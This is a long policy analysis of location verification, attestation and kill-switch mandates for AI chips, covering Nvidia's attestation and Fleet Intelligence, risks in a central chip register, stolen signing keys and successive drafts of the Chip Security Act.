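The provider's best defence would be for customers to override the check. If the revocation was plainly a mistake, they could set their verifiers to ignore it for a few days. A hospital might hesitate, because it couldn't easily distinguish a clerical error from a real theft of keys. If the law required the chips themselves to enforce the check, nobody outside the authority could override it, and revocation would effectively be a kill switch.

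Nvidia could correct a clerical error by changing its records, and verifiers would pick up the new answers within about a day. An intruder could be harder to stop, because the revocation service has to sign answers around the clock and so must keep a signing key accessible, consistent with the first premise of the escrow argument. Anyone who copied that key could keep forging answers after Nvidia corrected its records, if they could get the forgeries to the victim's verifier. In Nvidia's sample, the key's certificate was valid for three years and carried a standard marker that exempts it from revocation checks. Verifiers that followed the marker would accept the forgeries until the certificate expired or someone updated their software.

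An intruder would find it easier to attack every owner of a chip model than to attack one company. To stop a single provider, the intruder would need a list of its chips and would have to revoke 100,000 certificates. Revoking the one certificate for a chip model would make verifiers reject every chip of that model. Owners who didn't use attestation would be unaffected, so the damage would depend on how many customers and laws required attestation.

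An attacker could also block attestation without revoking anything. Intel warns that its service issues no verdict on an Nvidia chip if the Nvidia service it relies on is down. Nvidia's own verifier retries after a network error and then stops. An attacker who flooded Nvidia's service with traffic could therefore prevent new work from starting, but could not stop work already under way.

A government could get a similar result against one customer by ordering Nvidia to close that customer's account. Nvidia announced that its attestation services would require an account key from 15 August 2025. According to Intel's page from June 2026, the key is still optional, but customers without one may face slow or interrupted service.

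Nvidia offers a partial remedy called *Customer-Managed Attestation*, in which a customer stores the revocation data and correct hashes on its own premises. The site can then keep working through an outage. But its copy may be out of date, so the site might keep trusting a chip after Nvidia has learned that the chip's key was stolen.

### Tracking a chip by its identity

Attestation needs an identity that the owner can't change, so anyone who sees a chip's certificate can recognise that chip for the rest of its life. Nvidia states in its privacy notice that its attestation service collects internet addresses and each chip's unique identity and certificates, and deletes this data when it no longer needs it to run, secure or troubleshoot the service. A spy who copied these records could see which chips had started work, when, and from which networks. If 20,000 chips checked in from one company's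 network within an hour, the spy could reasonably guess that a large training run had begun.

Customers who verify reports themselves reveal less, but a live query to the revocation service still reveals which certificate they are checking. Storing revocation data on site avoids this.

The reports contain little else that is sensitive. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the chip's model and identity, its driver and firmware versions, whether debugging is on, and the status of its certificates. Nothing in the list describes the customer's work. The version numbers could help an attacker find machines that lack a security fix, and that is a good reason to limit who sees the reports.

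Removing the certificates wouldn't necessarily make chips anonymous. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes recognising a chip by the pattern of small delays across its processing units. The method is meant for rented chips that don't offer Nvidia's attestation, and it gives weaker guarantees than that attestation does. It doesn't rely on a maker's key that could be stolen or a certificate that the maker could revoke. But a spy who rents the same machine might be able to recognise the chip in the same way, and the owner can't change the pattern.

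### Reports on what a chip is doing

Today's reports contain too little for governments to check how developers train AI. O'Gara and colleagues divide the possible additions into signed totals of computation, classification of the work as AI or something else, and detailed checks of the model or its training data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes certificates that link a trained model to particular code and data, or a piece of text to the model that generated it. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a system beside each chip would examine the chip's work and give auditors only the result of an automated check.

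| Design | What the recipient learns | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's current attestation | Identity, model, software versions and certificate status | The customer and Nvidia |
| Totals of computation | How much computing a training run used | Regulators or auditors |
| Classification of work | Whether a chip is doing AI work, and at what stage | Regulators or auditors |
| Detailed checks | Chosen facts about the data, the model or its safety tests | Regulators, auditors or cloud companies |
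| Certificates for models and outputs | Which code and data produced a model, or which model produced a text | The other side of an agreement, possibly a rival state |
| Automated checks beside the chip | Whether the work complied with a rule | Auditors |

Even a report that gives only total operations can reveal a laboratory's plans. Suppose the laboratory trains a model on 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The chips do about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations a week and pass 10²⁶ on the 29th day. A rival who saw the weekly totals could divide them by the number of operations one chip does in a week to estimate how many chips were in use, and could tell when the run began from the week in which the totals jumped. Reporting only whether the run had passed 10²⁶ would reveal much less and might be all that the rule required.

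For a military user, the timing of chip use may be the most sensitive information. If a defence ministry's chips sat idle for months and then ran at full speed for a week, a foreign intelligence service might suspect that an operation was near without knowing what the chips had computed. Detailed checks could be worse, such as O'Gara and colleagues' example of checking whether training data includes material relevant to building weapons. For a weapons laboratory, the answer might be a state secret.

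Inspectors want complete records because a developer who could choose which chips to report on could hide a forbidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore looks for a way to stop the developer from deleting certificates or failing to make them. But a thief would learn more from stealing more complete records. O'Gara and colleagues would limit what data leaves the chip and require good security from whoever receives it.

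The more private designs are not ready. Ansari says chip-based proof of what a developer is running needs more research before regulators could rely on it, and cites an assessment that detailed checks are currently impossible without seeing the customer's code or data. A government in a hurry might therefore demand much more access than these designs are supposed to need.

Checking the work beside the chip would keep most secrets out of the regulator's files, so anyone who stole those files would learn little. But the checking system would need access to the work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also gives this system control over how the owner uses the chip, and requires it to resist attempts to extract data. If those defenses failed, an attacker who took over the system could read the work and stop it.

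## Location verification: timing checks and records of where chips are

A location check needs little access to the chip, because a server only has to time the chip's reply to a short message. But someone also has to keep a record of where each chip is supposed to be, and that record may be more useful to an outsider than the check.

### Timing a chip's reply

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in the glass fibre that carries most long-distance internet traffic. To locate a chip, a landmark server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its attestation key and sends it back. If the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 200t km, there and back, so the chip is no further away than

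d = 200t/2 = 100t km.

A round trip of 1 ms puts the chip within 100 km of the server, and one of 5 ms puts it within 500 km. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment briefly delays each message, and the chip needs time to sign. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. To keep that limit small, Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes adding a security layer to AI chips that would sign and return the message as fast as possible.

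A loose distance limit may be enough for export control. Singapore is almost 2,000 km from Hainan, an island off China's south coast. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 ms is within 1,000 km, so it could be in Malaysia or Indonesia but not in a data centre on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes this kind of check from the harder task of finding a chip that could be anywhere. It estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

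The figure of 200 km per millisecond is the speed of light in glass fibre. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a safer calculation would multiply the round-trip time by 150 instead of 100. IAPS also warns that smugglers could use private, uncongested fibre to return replies sooner than expected. This could defeat a system that estimates distance from typical internet speeds, but not one that uses the speed of light as its limit.

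An outsider who controls part of the network can add delay to a timing check but can't remove it by answering early on the chip's behalf, because the answer requires the chip's secret key and a number that the server has only just chosen. Satellite positioning has no such protection. IAPS says that equipment costing about $200 can fake GPS signals, so an outsider near a data centre might make an honest owner's chips appear to be in another country.

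An intruder who had copied a chip's key could still make the chip look closer to a landmark server than it is, by answering from a machine beside the server. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising chips by physical fingerprints instead of stored keys, and their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. An intruder who had broken into the landmark server wouldn't need a key, because they could record a false response time.

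### False alarms

An outsider on the network can make a chip look missing. Suppose a chip that is where it should be normally answers a server in Singapore in 3 ms, which puts it within 300 km. If an attacker delays each reply by 20 ms, the limit grows to 2,300 km, which includes the Chinese island of Hainan. The check can then no longer rule out that the chip is in China, though it doesn't show that the chip is there. The attacker could also block the replies altogether.

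IAPS suggests that regulators should be suspicious of chips that stop reporting, that they can't locate, or whose response delay suddenly changes. Anyone who controlled a data centre's internet connection could cause all three. A company might do this to get a competitor into trouble with export officials, and a smuggling ring might do it to keep investigators busy elsewhere.

The attack is hard to sustain. A single fast reply clears the chip, so the attacker has to delay every one. If 5% of the replies slip through on time, the chance that 100 checks in a row all come back slow is

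0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

The owner could also answer through a second internet connection. Investigators would avoid most false alarms by waiting a few days before acting. If 20,000 chips in one building went missing in the same minute, they would probably suspect a network fault.

A landmark server that records false times is a bigger problem, because honest replies don't correct it. Other servers can expose it if their distance limits contradict its own. For example, a chip can't be within 100 km of both Singapore and Tokyo. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a protocol that signs the timing measurements and is designed to give a correct location even if a large fraction of the participants cheat.

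The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. If the owner gets a letter or a visit, an honest owner loses some time. IAPS also discusses "region locking", in which a chip stops working or loses some of its capabilities if nobody can verify its location. An outsider could then stop chips just by delaying their traffic, without stealing a key or breaking into a server. A region lock would therefore need the same protection, such as a long grace period, as a short licence. Chips may come to make the necessary measurements even without region locking. An engineer quoted by Semiconductor Engineering proposes that a chip measure its distance from trusted servers during start-up, so that it could distinguish North America from north-east Asia.

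The Chip Security Act would not require a region lock. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the bill cannot be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group, which is campaigning for the bill, describes this as a ban, but the quoted words would still let a chip maker add a region lock voluntarily.

An outsider could also do damage just by falsifying the records of where chips are. IAPS compares location checks to the registers of stolen phones that mobile networks keep so they can refuse those phones service. If chip makers or cloud companies refused updates or contracts to the owner of any chip listed as missing, a false entry would hurt an honest owner even though the chip still worked.

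### What a register of chips would contain

A timing check can catch a diverted chip only if someone knows where the chip should be. According to IAPS, a central register might list details such as each chip's identity number, its buyer, and the place or country where it is installed. The register would also have to name the new owner to remain useful after a resale.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also makes Burga's point that timing checks reveal only a rough location, and the published figures support it. IAPS estimates that timing methods are precise to within roughly 10 to 1,000 km. CSET's estimate is about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which takes the figure from Tech Times. A circle with a radius of 32 km covers about 3,200 square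 kilometres, more than four times the area of Singapore, so at that precision the check can't distinguish one data centre there from another.

But these figures apply only to the timing measurements. The register would probably be far more precise than any timing check, because an official who follows up a failed check needs an address to visit. Someone who stole the register would get those addresses, even if the timings were coarse.

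An ordinary thief would want the register of chip locations because a single server full of AI chips can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the register would help them find small sites with many chips and few guards. A spy would be more interested in who owns the chips. If a little-known company had bought 5,000 chips and a defence ministry later took them over, the register might be the only place where both facts appeared together.

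A military planner would want to know how an enemy's computing is spread across its territory, including its backup sites. The largest data centres are hard to keep secret, because companies announce them and satellites can photograph them, so the register would mainly add the number and type of chips inside. It would reveal more about medium-sized sites, which look like any other warehouse or office.

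The column that records failed checks might be the most valuable. The hackers who broke into Google's surveillance database apparently wanted to learn which Chinese agents the Americans had noticed. A government buying smuggled chips could similarly use this column to find out which of its suppliers were under suspicion and replace them before investigators arrived.

Once someone steals a copy of the register of chip locations, nobody can take it back, but it becomes less useful over time. Chips that have been running in one building for years tend to stay there until the owner replaces them, so the copy might remain accurate for several years and then become useless. The thief would need continuing access to track new purchases.

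### CSET's case for one central system

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the fullest comparison of ways to find chips. It covers physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by GPS, nearby networks or timing checks. Feldgoise told Tavenner in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only timing checks and physical inspections currently met all four criteria. The others weren't secure enough, and some also weren't accurate or verifiable enough.

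In this debate, "secure" usually means hard for a smuggler to fool. An outsider trying to corrupt an honest owner's result would have different options, as the comparison below shows. The ranges for the three geolocation methods come from IAPS.

| Method | Precision | How an outsider could corrupt the result |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | 3 to 100 m | Broadcast false satellite signals nearby |
| Nearby networks | 50 to 500 m | Imitate local transmitters |
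| Timing check | 10 to 1,000 km | Delay or block the chip's replies |
| Video inspection | The site itself | Replace the video with a fake |
| Physical inspection | The site itself | Bribe or impersonate an inspector |

Timing checks are the least precise of the five methods, but they also give an outside attacker the least freedom, because adding delay can't make a chip appear to be in a place the attacker chooses.

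Feldgoise and his colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. CSET concluded that a timing system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help by producing leads for investigators and making smuggling more expensive. It added that the method's serious shortcomings had received too little attention. For instance, timing checks can't show who is using a chip, so they miss a Chinese company that rents computing in Malaysia.

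The simulations compared the number of chips diverted with the money spent. A cheaper method could still be the worse choice if the theft of its records did enough harm, and that harm is hard to express in money.

CSET recommends letting each responsible company choose its own method at first, then letting BIS require particular methods after a trial period. This also makes sense for security, because it gives testers time to find flaws in a method before it becomes compulsory. In the long run, CSET prefers a centralised system in which one entity keeps the records and a certified third party runs the servers.

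That advice is in tension with the premise about concentrated targets. Suppose 20 companies each keep records on a twentieth of the chips, and each has an independent 5% chance of a break-in every year. The chance that at least one company loses its records is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%,

but the average loss is only 5% of the records, and an intruder would almost never get them all. A central operator with the same 5% risk would have the same average loss, all of it in rare disasters. If better protection cut the operator's risk to 2%, the average loss would fall to 2%.

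A company that cared only about its own entry would then be safer with the central operator, but a government worried about an enemy obtaining the complete register would be less safe, because that risk would rise from practically zero to 2% a year. The 2% estimate might also be too low. A complete register would justify a far more expensive attack than any one company's share of it, so even an operator with excellent security could be breached more often than a careless company that attackers had overlooked.

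CSET still has good reasons to centralise the records. Chips change hands several times, and a chip that passes from a distributor to a reseller can be lost between their records. Chip makers also have a commercial reason not to search too hard for missing customers. A certified third party would address this conflict of interest, but the records would be just as attractive to attackers. A certified operator would also have vendors, and the FBI's surveillance network was breached through an internet provider's vendor.

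Keeping the timing checks separate from the records of owners and addresses would limit what a thief could learn from one break-in. The operator of the landmark servers needs each chip's identity number and timings, but not its owner's name or address. Whoever holds the addresses needs to know only which chips failed. A thief who broke into the timing servers would then get a list of identity numbers and rough distances. The separation would be incomplete, because the servers also receive the internet address from which each chip answers, and this often identifies the data centre's operator.

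### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

A large collection of such data already exists. In December 2025, Nvidia published a blog post titled "Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management". The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, is free, and Martin reports that Nvidia offers it as a managed service and as an open-source project. It checks the chips' integrity, monitors their health and gives a company an overview of its chips around the world. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be.

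Nvidia later required some cloud providers to use the tool, which had been optional. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. A requirement for neoclouds outside the United States followed on 30 November, and Nvidia described the tool as a way to verify chips for BIS audits. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not say what would happen to a provider that refused.

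The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as the largest training runs use. Voltgrid News, relying on Tech Times, reports that its attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on older ones such as the H100. Without attestation, the reply is unsigned, so a fast reply shows that some machine is near the server but not which chip it contains.

The functions that Nvidia advertises all gather information, and none would stop or slow a chip. Because the code is open, an owner's engineers can check what the software is able to do. An owner could also deny the software permission to change the chips' settings, since it doesn't need that permission to read a temperature. The larger risk is that an intruder could slip malicious code into an update, which might reach every customer who installed it automatically, even if the original version was harmless. Most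 management software carries this risk, including the software that cloud companies already use.

Health data has received too little attention. It typically includes each chip's temperature and power draw, which rise when a training run begins and fall when it ends. Someone who stole these readings could follow a company's work much as they could with stolen totals of its computation. A provider that only has to prove where its chips are would be safer if it could turn off the other monitoring.

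Fleet Intelligence also weakens the claim that tracking can't work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, came out against the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's engineers had privately said they could of course track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this, and there is no written record of what the engineers said. Still, eight months after the association's statement, Nvidia made a location tool compulsory for some of its customers.

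### New ways in and existing channels

Critics say location checks would create a new way to break into the chips. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to a report carried by Vietnam Star. China's government has an interest in chips that nobody can trace, but Nvidia has raised the same fear about backdoors.

Supporters reply that the checks would use functions the chips already have. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that advanced chips can already prove their identity to a distant server, and that engineers have demonstrated timing checks on Nvidia H100s. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, which sells location checks, calls the chip's identity key "unextractable". That word is too strong, because researchers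 extracted attestation keys from other processors in 2025.

The supporters are mostly right about servers that are already online and already answer attestation requests. The timing check adds only an incoming random number and an outgoing signature. The landmark server holds no key that could command a chip or read its data, so an intruder who took it over could falsify results but not control any chips. The escrow argument's first premise, that a powerful key is always within reach, therefore hardly applies.

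This reply assumes that the check stays that simple, and it would be weaker if the same software accepted remote instructions or if regulators later wanted to know more than a chip's location. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that location means little without context, because a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. If that is correct, regulators who began with location would soon want users' names as well, which would make the register a more attractive target for attackers.

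The reply also assumes that the chip is online. Some military and commercial sites keep their machines disconnected so that nobody can reach them from outside, and a timing check would create a way in. High-security sites sometimes use links that physically carry data in only one direction, but a timing check needs both a request and a response. A site could reduce the danger by starting every exchange itself and refusing all other incoming traffic. It could also pass messages through a small separate machine that accepts nothing longer than a random number. Even with these precautions, the machines would lose their main protection, which was being disconnected.

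The Chip Security Act would apparently not force disconnected data centres online. CAIS Action Fund says the bill protects them by allowing periodic on-site audits instead. It also says that companies, rather than the government, would prove where their chips are. Under the bill's flexible approach, companies could therefore keep much of the sensitive data to themselves, except for any records the government could demand. CSET's central system would weaken that protection in exchange for better enforcement.

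Inspections have their own advantages. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* considers them effective but so laborious and costly that they suit only high-risk exports. It also notes that timing checks reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, where an inspector can simply count the boxes. At a large site, the inspector needn't examine every chip. If 5% of the chips are missing and the inspector asks to see 60 picked at random from the delivery records, the chance of catching at least one gap is

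1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

The owner could still borrow chips from elsewhere for the day, so the inspector would have to check the chips' identity numbers and give little notice. Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers' sites as well as requiring its software.

Unlike a timing signal, an inspector goes inside the building, so a spy service might recruit one or send a device in with the equipment. But inspectors don't need a register that is always online. Their office can keep the addresses on a disconnected computer and give each inspector only that week's sites, so a bribed inspector could sell only a few addresses.

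## What a legal mandate adds to the control that chip makers already have

A chip's maker already has more control over it than any landmark server or inspector would get. Nvidia's chips run any firmware that Nvidia has signed. Even without a mandate, the company could sign a version that shut down every chip whose owner installed it.

The strongest reply to the escrow argument is that buyers of AI chips already face the risk that the maker, or a thief who takes over its signing system, will disable their hardware. A mandated feature that relies on the same company, keys and channels would leave that risk about the same. CAIS Action Fund makes a similar argument about timing checks, which it says would use the secure channels that already carry Nvidia's attestation reports. Ozzie used the same reasoning when he compared escrow keys with update keys.

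Makers have somewhat less control today than the reply suggests. Nvidia publishes firmware for data-centre chips, but the owner normally decides when to install it, and a careful cloud company tries an update on a few machines first. Firmware that immediately stopped chips working would probably reach only those machines. Automatic updates lack this protection. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that installed itself and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A mandated feature that had to carry out an authority's commands immediately would be more like an automatic update, because the owner could not test each command first.

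The reply can also confuse the proportion of risk that a mandate adds with the amount. Let b be the yearly chance that an attacker disables a company's chips through the maker's existing powers, and m the chance of doing so through a separate route that the mandate opens. If the two are independent, the total is

b + m(1 − b).

If m is 1%, the mandate adds about one percentage point to the total whether b is 10% or 1%. The total rises from 10% to 10.9% in the first case and from 1% to 1.99% in the second. The increase looks smaller when existing security is poor, but the owner's extra expected loss is nearly the same. The reply therefore succeeds only if m is small, which means the mandate must open hardly any new routes of attack.

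### Stolen signing keys

Thieves have already stolen signing keys from a chip maker. In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$, which included teenagers, broke into Nvidia and claimed to have copied about a terabyte of data. The group leaked files that included two certificates, with their secret keys, that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because of a compatibility rule for old certificates. Within days, other criminals were using them to sign malware so that it appeared to come from Nvidia. These certificates did not sign the firmware inside Nvidia's chips, and there is no public evidence that Lapsus$ got the key that does.

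Lapsus$ also threatened to publish more files unless Nvidia removed a limiter from some of its gaming cards. The limiter roughly halved the speed at which the cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Nvidia had added it because miners were buying cards meant for gamers. The demand was closer to evasion than to hijacking, but it shows that a restriction in a chip can lead extortionists to target the company that maintains it. Nvidia had already accidentally removed the limiter from one model in 2021 by releasing a test driver.

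In 2023, a ransomware gang broke into the Taiwanese computer maker MSI, demanded $4 million, and published stolen files. The security company Binarly found keys in them for signing the firmware of 57 MSI products, and keys for 116 products that used Boot Guard, an Intel feature that checks a computer's first instructions when it starts. Boot Guard compares the maker's key with a value permanently burned into the machine at the factory, so MSI could not replace the leaked Boot Guard keys in computers it had already sold. Petrie's embedded blocks would have the same problem if their signing key leaked, because the authority's public key is wired into the chip.

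Microsoft lost a more heavily used kind of key. In 2023 hackers working for China used one of its signing keys to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in, and read email at 22 organisations. The victims included Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, whose department would enforce a chip mandate. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in 2021. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open government accounts too. The State Department noticed the intrusion after about a month, thanks to detailed logs that it paid extra for, and Microsoft replaced the key within about two weeks.

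A key that signs logins has to be available all day, so the theft of Microsoft's key fits the escrow argument's first premise better than any of the wiretap cases. It doesn't prove the premise, because the US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers got the key.

All three companies held these keys for their own business reasons, so the loss of the keys supports the claim that a dangerous power already exists. It also suggests that m may not be small if a government agency has to guard a new key of its own, because the agency would face the same thieves and probably have less experience.

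### What could be new

Someone would have to issue the mandated licences. If a regulator issued them with its own key, thieves would have a second organisation to attack, and Nvidia's firmware key would still be as valuable to them as before. The regulator could instead tell Nvidia what to sign. That would avoid a second key, but more people could then cause Nvidia to use its existing one.

The issuer would also use its key more often than a phone maker, which signs updates only occasionally. If 100,000 chips each needed a new licence every 90 days, the issuer would sign about 1,100 a day. A regulator could remove most of the extra exposure by signing a whole quarter's licences in one session and returning the key to a vault. Customers with new or replacement chips would then have to wait for the next session, unless those chips shipped with a starter licence.

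Several companies design AI chips, which currently limits the damage a thief could do with one company's key. Nvidia's key, for example, is useless against chips from AMD or Google. A law would remove this protection if it put one government key in every company's chips, but not if it let each company meet the requirement in its own way.

Owners would also lose the right to refuse outside control of their chips. At present, a cloud company can keep the old firmware if it distrusts an update, and can disconnect its machines if it suspects a break-in. If the law treated either step as tampering, a company defending itself against a hijacker would be hard to distinguish from a smuggler trying to evade the controls.

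A mandate might also make it harder for the maker to resist government demands. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write and sign software that would help it guess the passcode of a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple resisted, arguing in part that the government was forcing it to create something that did not exist. The FBI dropped the case after paying someone else to unlock the phone, so the courts never settled the point. A chip maker that already had a working disable function could not make that argument in the United States or in any other country where it does business.

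### The Chip Security Act, 2025 to 2026

The bill closest to passing in Washington would require much less than a kill switch or a licence, but its first version would have allowed both. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with seven co-sponsors from both parties. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in every advanced AI chip before export. Commerce would then have had to study further mechanisms, including checks on a chip's workload and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and require any it judged appropriate. It could have chosen these mechanisms to serve any national security or foreign policy objective.

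Huizenga's later drafts dropped the most intrusive parts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up version from July, struck out the studies of workloads and of modified functionality. It added a clause about kill switches and a list of acceptable methods that included inspections. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft from August, kept these changes.

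The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute version of Representative Huizenga's Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Three months later, Huizenga offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

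| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for first requirements | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Accepted methods | Location verification | Audits, company attestations, location checks or others | The same |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Required | Required | Commerce may require them |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |
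| Record of each chip's location and user | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Disabling chips | Commerce must study methods | Required mechanisms must not affect a chip's functionality | Nothing directs Commerce to require a kill switch |

The risk of hijacking depends most on which methods the mandate accepts, because some add no code to the chip. The June amendment lists on-site audits, periodic attestations, timing checks with a landmark server, and any other method that Commerce finds reliable. An attestation here is a company's formal statement that it still controls all its chips, not a signed report from a chip. A company that relied on audits or such statements would give a hacker no new way into its hardware.

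However, companies may not get to choose which method they use. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that Commerce decides which methods are acceptable. Under the June amendment, Commerce can also set different requirements for different regions and companies. Varying the requirements could keep one flaw from affecting every exported chip, but Commerce could also use this power to require timing checks in, for instance, south-east Asia.

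The bill would not let Commerce mandate a location check that "requires physical changes to hardware". The August draft had ruled out any mandatory "hardware-based" location check, which might have excluded even a timing check that uses the secret key already inside the chip. The newer wording allows that check but still rules out new location circuits. This limit covers only location checks, so Commerce could apparently require other new circuits if it later decided that chips needed better protection against tampering. Faults in circuits are much harder to fix than faults in software.

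### The kill-switch clause

The kill-switch clause in the June amendment only prevents anyone from interpreting the section to "direct" the commerce secretary to require a kill switch or any other mechanism that may hinder a chip. This is weaker than CAIS Action Fund's claim that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

The clause governs how officials and courts interpret this one section of law. It creates no offence, and another item in the same list leaves the secretary's other export-control powers unchanged. Commerce already attaches conditions to export licences, so a future secretary could try to require a disable function as a licence condition without the Chip Security Act. It is unclear whether a court would accept that.

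The word "direct" also leaves room for dispute. Elsewhere, the section says the secretary "may" require stronger mechanisms after a study. An aggressive lawyer could argue that the clause only means the section does not compel a kill switch, and that the secretary is still free to require one. The better reading is probably that Congress did not want the section used for kill switches at all, but drafters who wanted a ban could have written that the secretary may not require one.

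CAIS Action Fund also describes the bill as banning backdoors and spyware, but the June amendment uses neither word. The closest protection is against mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. The word "meaningfully" is a recent addition; the 2025 drafts covered mechanisms that would undermine cybersecurity to any degree. There was a practical reason to soften the wording, because any added software carries some risk and critics could have used the earlier version against almost all of it. The bill doesn't define the new threshold, and Commerce would judge its own mechanisms against it.

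FDD Action, which also supports the bill, describes it more carefully in its *Action Alert* (2026). The alert refers to a rule of construction that keeps the required mechanisms from affecting how chips function. That is a real concession compared with the May 2025 bill, which ordered a study of how to make mechanisms that would affect how chips function.

### A government record of chips and users

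The proposed power to collect data has grown since 2025. Every version of the bill would let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The first version let it demand the information for this only from companies with an export licence or similar permission. The March text also covered companies that need no licence, according to the Congressional Budget Office's estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The June amendment covers anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, overseeing, distributing or exporting the chips.

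CAIS Action Fund's assurance that data "stays with companies unless there's a problem to report" therefore depends on Commerce, which could instead choose to build a central register. Some supporters want that register. Rehman, who stresses having no legal background, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty on AI.

Foreign intelligence services have repeatedly broken into the Commerce Department, which would keep this record. In 2006 the *Washington Post* reported that hackers working through Chinese servers had got into computers at the department's export control bureau, BIS, which had to replace hundreds of machines. In 2020 suspected Russian hackers entered Commerce and other agencies through a signed update from the software company SolarWinds. In 2023 hackers got into Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's emails.

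The budget office expects the bill to create enough extra work at BIS for ten employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. It expects them to write regulations, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. It doesn't list guarding a global register from foreign spies, so the estimate is probably too low if Commerce uses its power to create one. The June amendment requires Commerce to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity when it develops stronger mechanisms, but sets no similar duty for the register.

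### Checking for new vulnerabilities

The June amendment requires Commerce to look for security flaws, but only late in its schedule. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the schedule would run as follows.

- By late July 2027, Commerce would tell Congress which mechanisms it planned to propose.
- By late September 2027, it would publish draft regulations.
- By the end of 2027, it would issue the final rule and require the first mechanisms.
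- By the end of 2028, it would report on possible improvements, including their potential to introduce "new vulnerabilities into the products".

The explicit duty to analyse vulnerabilities would thus fall due a year after the first mechanisms became compulsory. It covers the methods Commerce is considering as improvements, but not necessarily those already in use. The earlier study must cover cost, feasibility and effectiveness against smuggling. Commerce must consult security experts for it and follow best practice, so it would probably hear about serious flaws, but no clause requires it to publish a security analysis before the rule takes effect. Moving that analysis into the first report would take little extra work.

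Commerce would also need a way to respond if researchers found a dangerous flaw in a compulsory mechanism. The amendment contains a waiver, but to use it the secretary must find that the mechanisms burden American competitiveness, conflict with national security and leave a problem with foreign chips that other export powers can't solve. The secretary must then give Congress 30 days' notice. A security flaw alone would not meet those conditions. Commerce could probably change its rule or accept audits in the meantime, and would be wise to plan for this before the rule takes effect.

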